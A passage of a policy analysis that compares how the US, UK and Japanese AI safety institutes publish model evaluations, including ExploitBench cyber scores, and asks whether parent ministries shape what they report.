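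Japan's results make it harder to argue that security rules out all such publication. Its institute tested models on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22 points out of 16, and GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34. The institute published the American model's name and score, with no known objection from Washington. However, publishing the score carried little risk, because Opus 4.8 was already on public sale and was weaker at this task than GLM-5.3, which anyone could download.

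The joint report on Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI refers to "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" without naming them, though CAISI had named three American models in its GLM-5.2 appendix a week earlier. NIST updated its page on 12 August, three weeks after publication. Comparing the updated page with a copy saved in July and with UK AISI's copy would show whether either body had identified the models more fully.

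### Using one institute to check another's numbers

A comparison institute can also help test whether a parent has slanted a result. 日本時事新聞 reports that the US institute gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points on ExploitBench, against Japan's 8.34 and the developer's own 8.70. The US institute counted the best of three attempts at each task, while Japan allowed only one, so the American score should be higher. The three bodies had different reasons to want a high or low score, so their rough agreement is good evidence that Commerce didn't distort the US figure.

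The Japanese test also shows that an honest institute can easily get a result that looks suspicious. In its first run, GLM-5.3 averaged only 0.61 points, well below the older GLM-5.2. Staff found from the logs that the model had never called the scoring tool in 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, then repeated the test. Calls to the tool rose from 19 to 181, and the score rose almost fourteenfold. Critics might have accused the institute of playing down a Chinese threat if it had published the first score, or accused its ministry of holding up the report if staff had taken two months to find the fault.

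Gaps in the British record are another useful check on whether missing publications reflect a parent ministry's influence. The UK institute has no post on GLM-5.3, which both other institutes assessed. In July, it also said it intended to test Kimi K3 more fully once the model's weights were public, which the developer had planned for the end of that month. No such results had appeared on its blog by 26 October. It is hard to see why the Cabinet Office would want to hide findings about Chinese models. A likelier reason is that the institute discovered an accident on 28 July and then spent time making its test systems more secure. If the same gap had appeared in the American record, an outsider might have immediately blamed Commerce.

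Counting an institute's publications can miss work that appears elsewhere. In October the company Scale AI released DualChem, a test of the chemical risks of AI models, through a partnership with the US institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The US institute is also taking comments until 22 February 2027 on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The institute is still explaining how to run tests, even though American test results have stayed out of public view.

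### Economic parents and copied policies

Even a complete table would leave two problems. The first is that the known parents are too alike. DSIT, the Commerce Department and Canada's industry ministry all exist partly to promote technology or business, and Japan's economy ministry oversees the agency that houses the country's institute. If every such ministry discouraged research on job losses, all their institutes would neglect the subject and the neglect would look like a trend in the field. The second problem is that where parents do differ, other differences make their influence hard to isolate. Singapore's university centre is a more useful contrast, but it also differs in size and in the kind of work it does. Britain's transfer of its institute to the Cabinet Office might have helped, but a new prime minister took office at the same time and the testing accident happened eight days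 later.

Confidentiality terms may also differ between countries. The White House finalised its framework for testing advanced models in August but has not released it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. American developers may have obtained promises of secrecy from the US government that they never sought from the UK government.

The other problem is copying, and the evidence for it is unusually clear in Japan. Japan's prime minister set the UK institute's staff total as a target. AISI Japan still cites the UK institute's 2023 founding paper beside its own definition of AI safety, so Japan's continued attention to fairness may partly reflect an older British idea that Britain has since dropped. Footnotes, shared phrases and the dates of joint meetings can help an investigator tell a copied policy from one that two governments reached separately.

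If Canada's institute does belong to the industry ministry, it would be the most informative one to examine next, because Canada has kept the same ruling party. If its current agenda still includes bias research, an industry ministry as parent is not enough to remove the topic. If the agenda no longer includes it, the topic can be removed without a change of ruling party, and the case against economic ministries as parents becomes stronger, unless Canada was following the United States.
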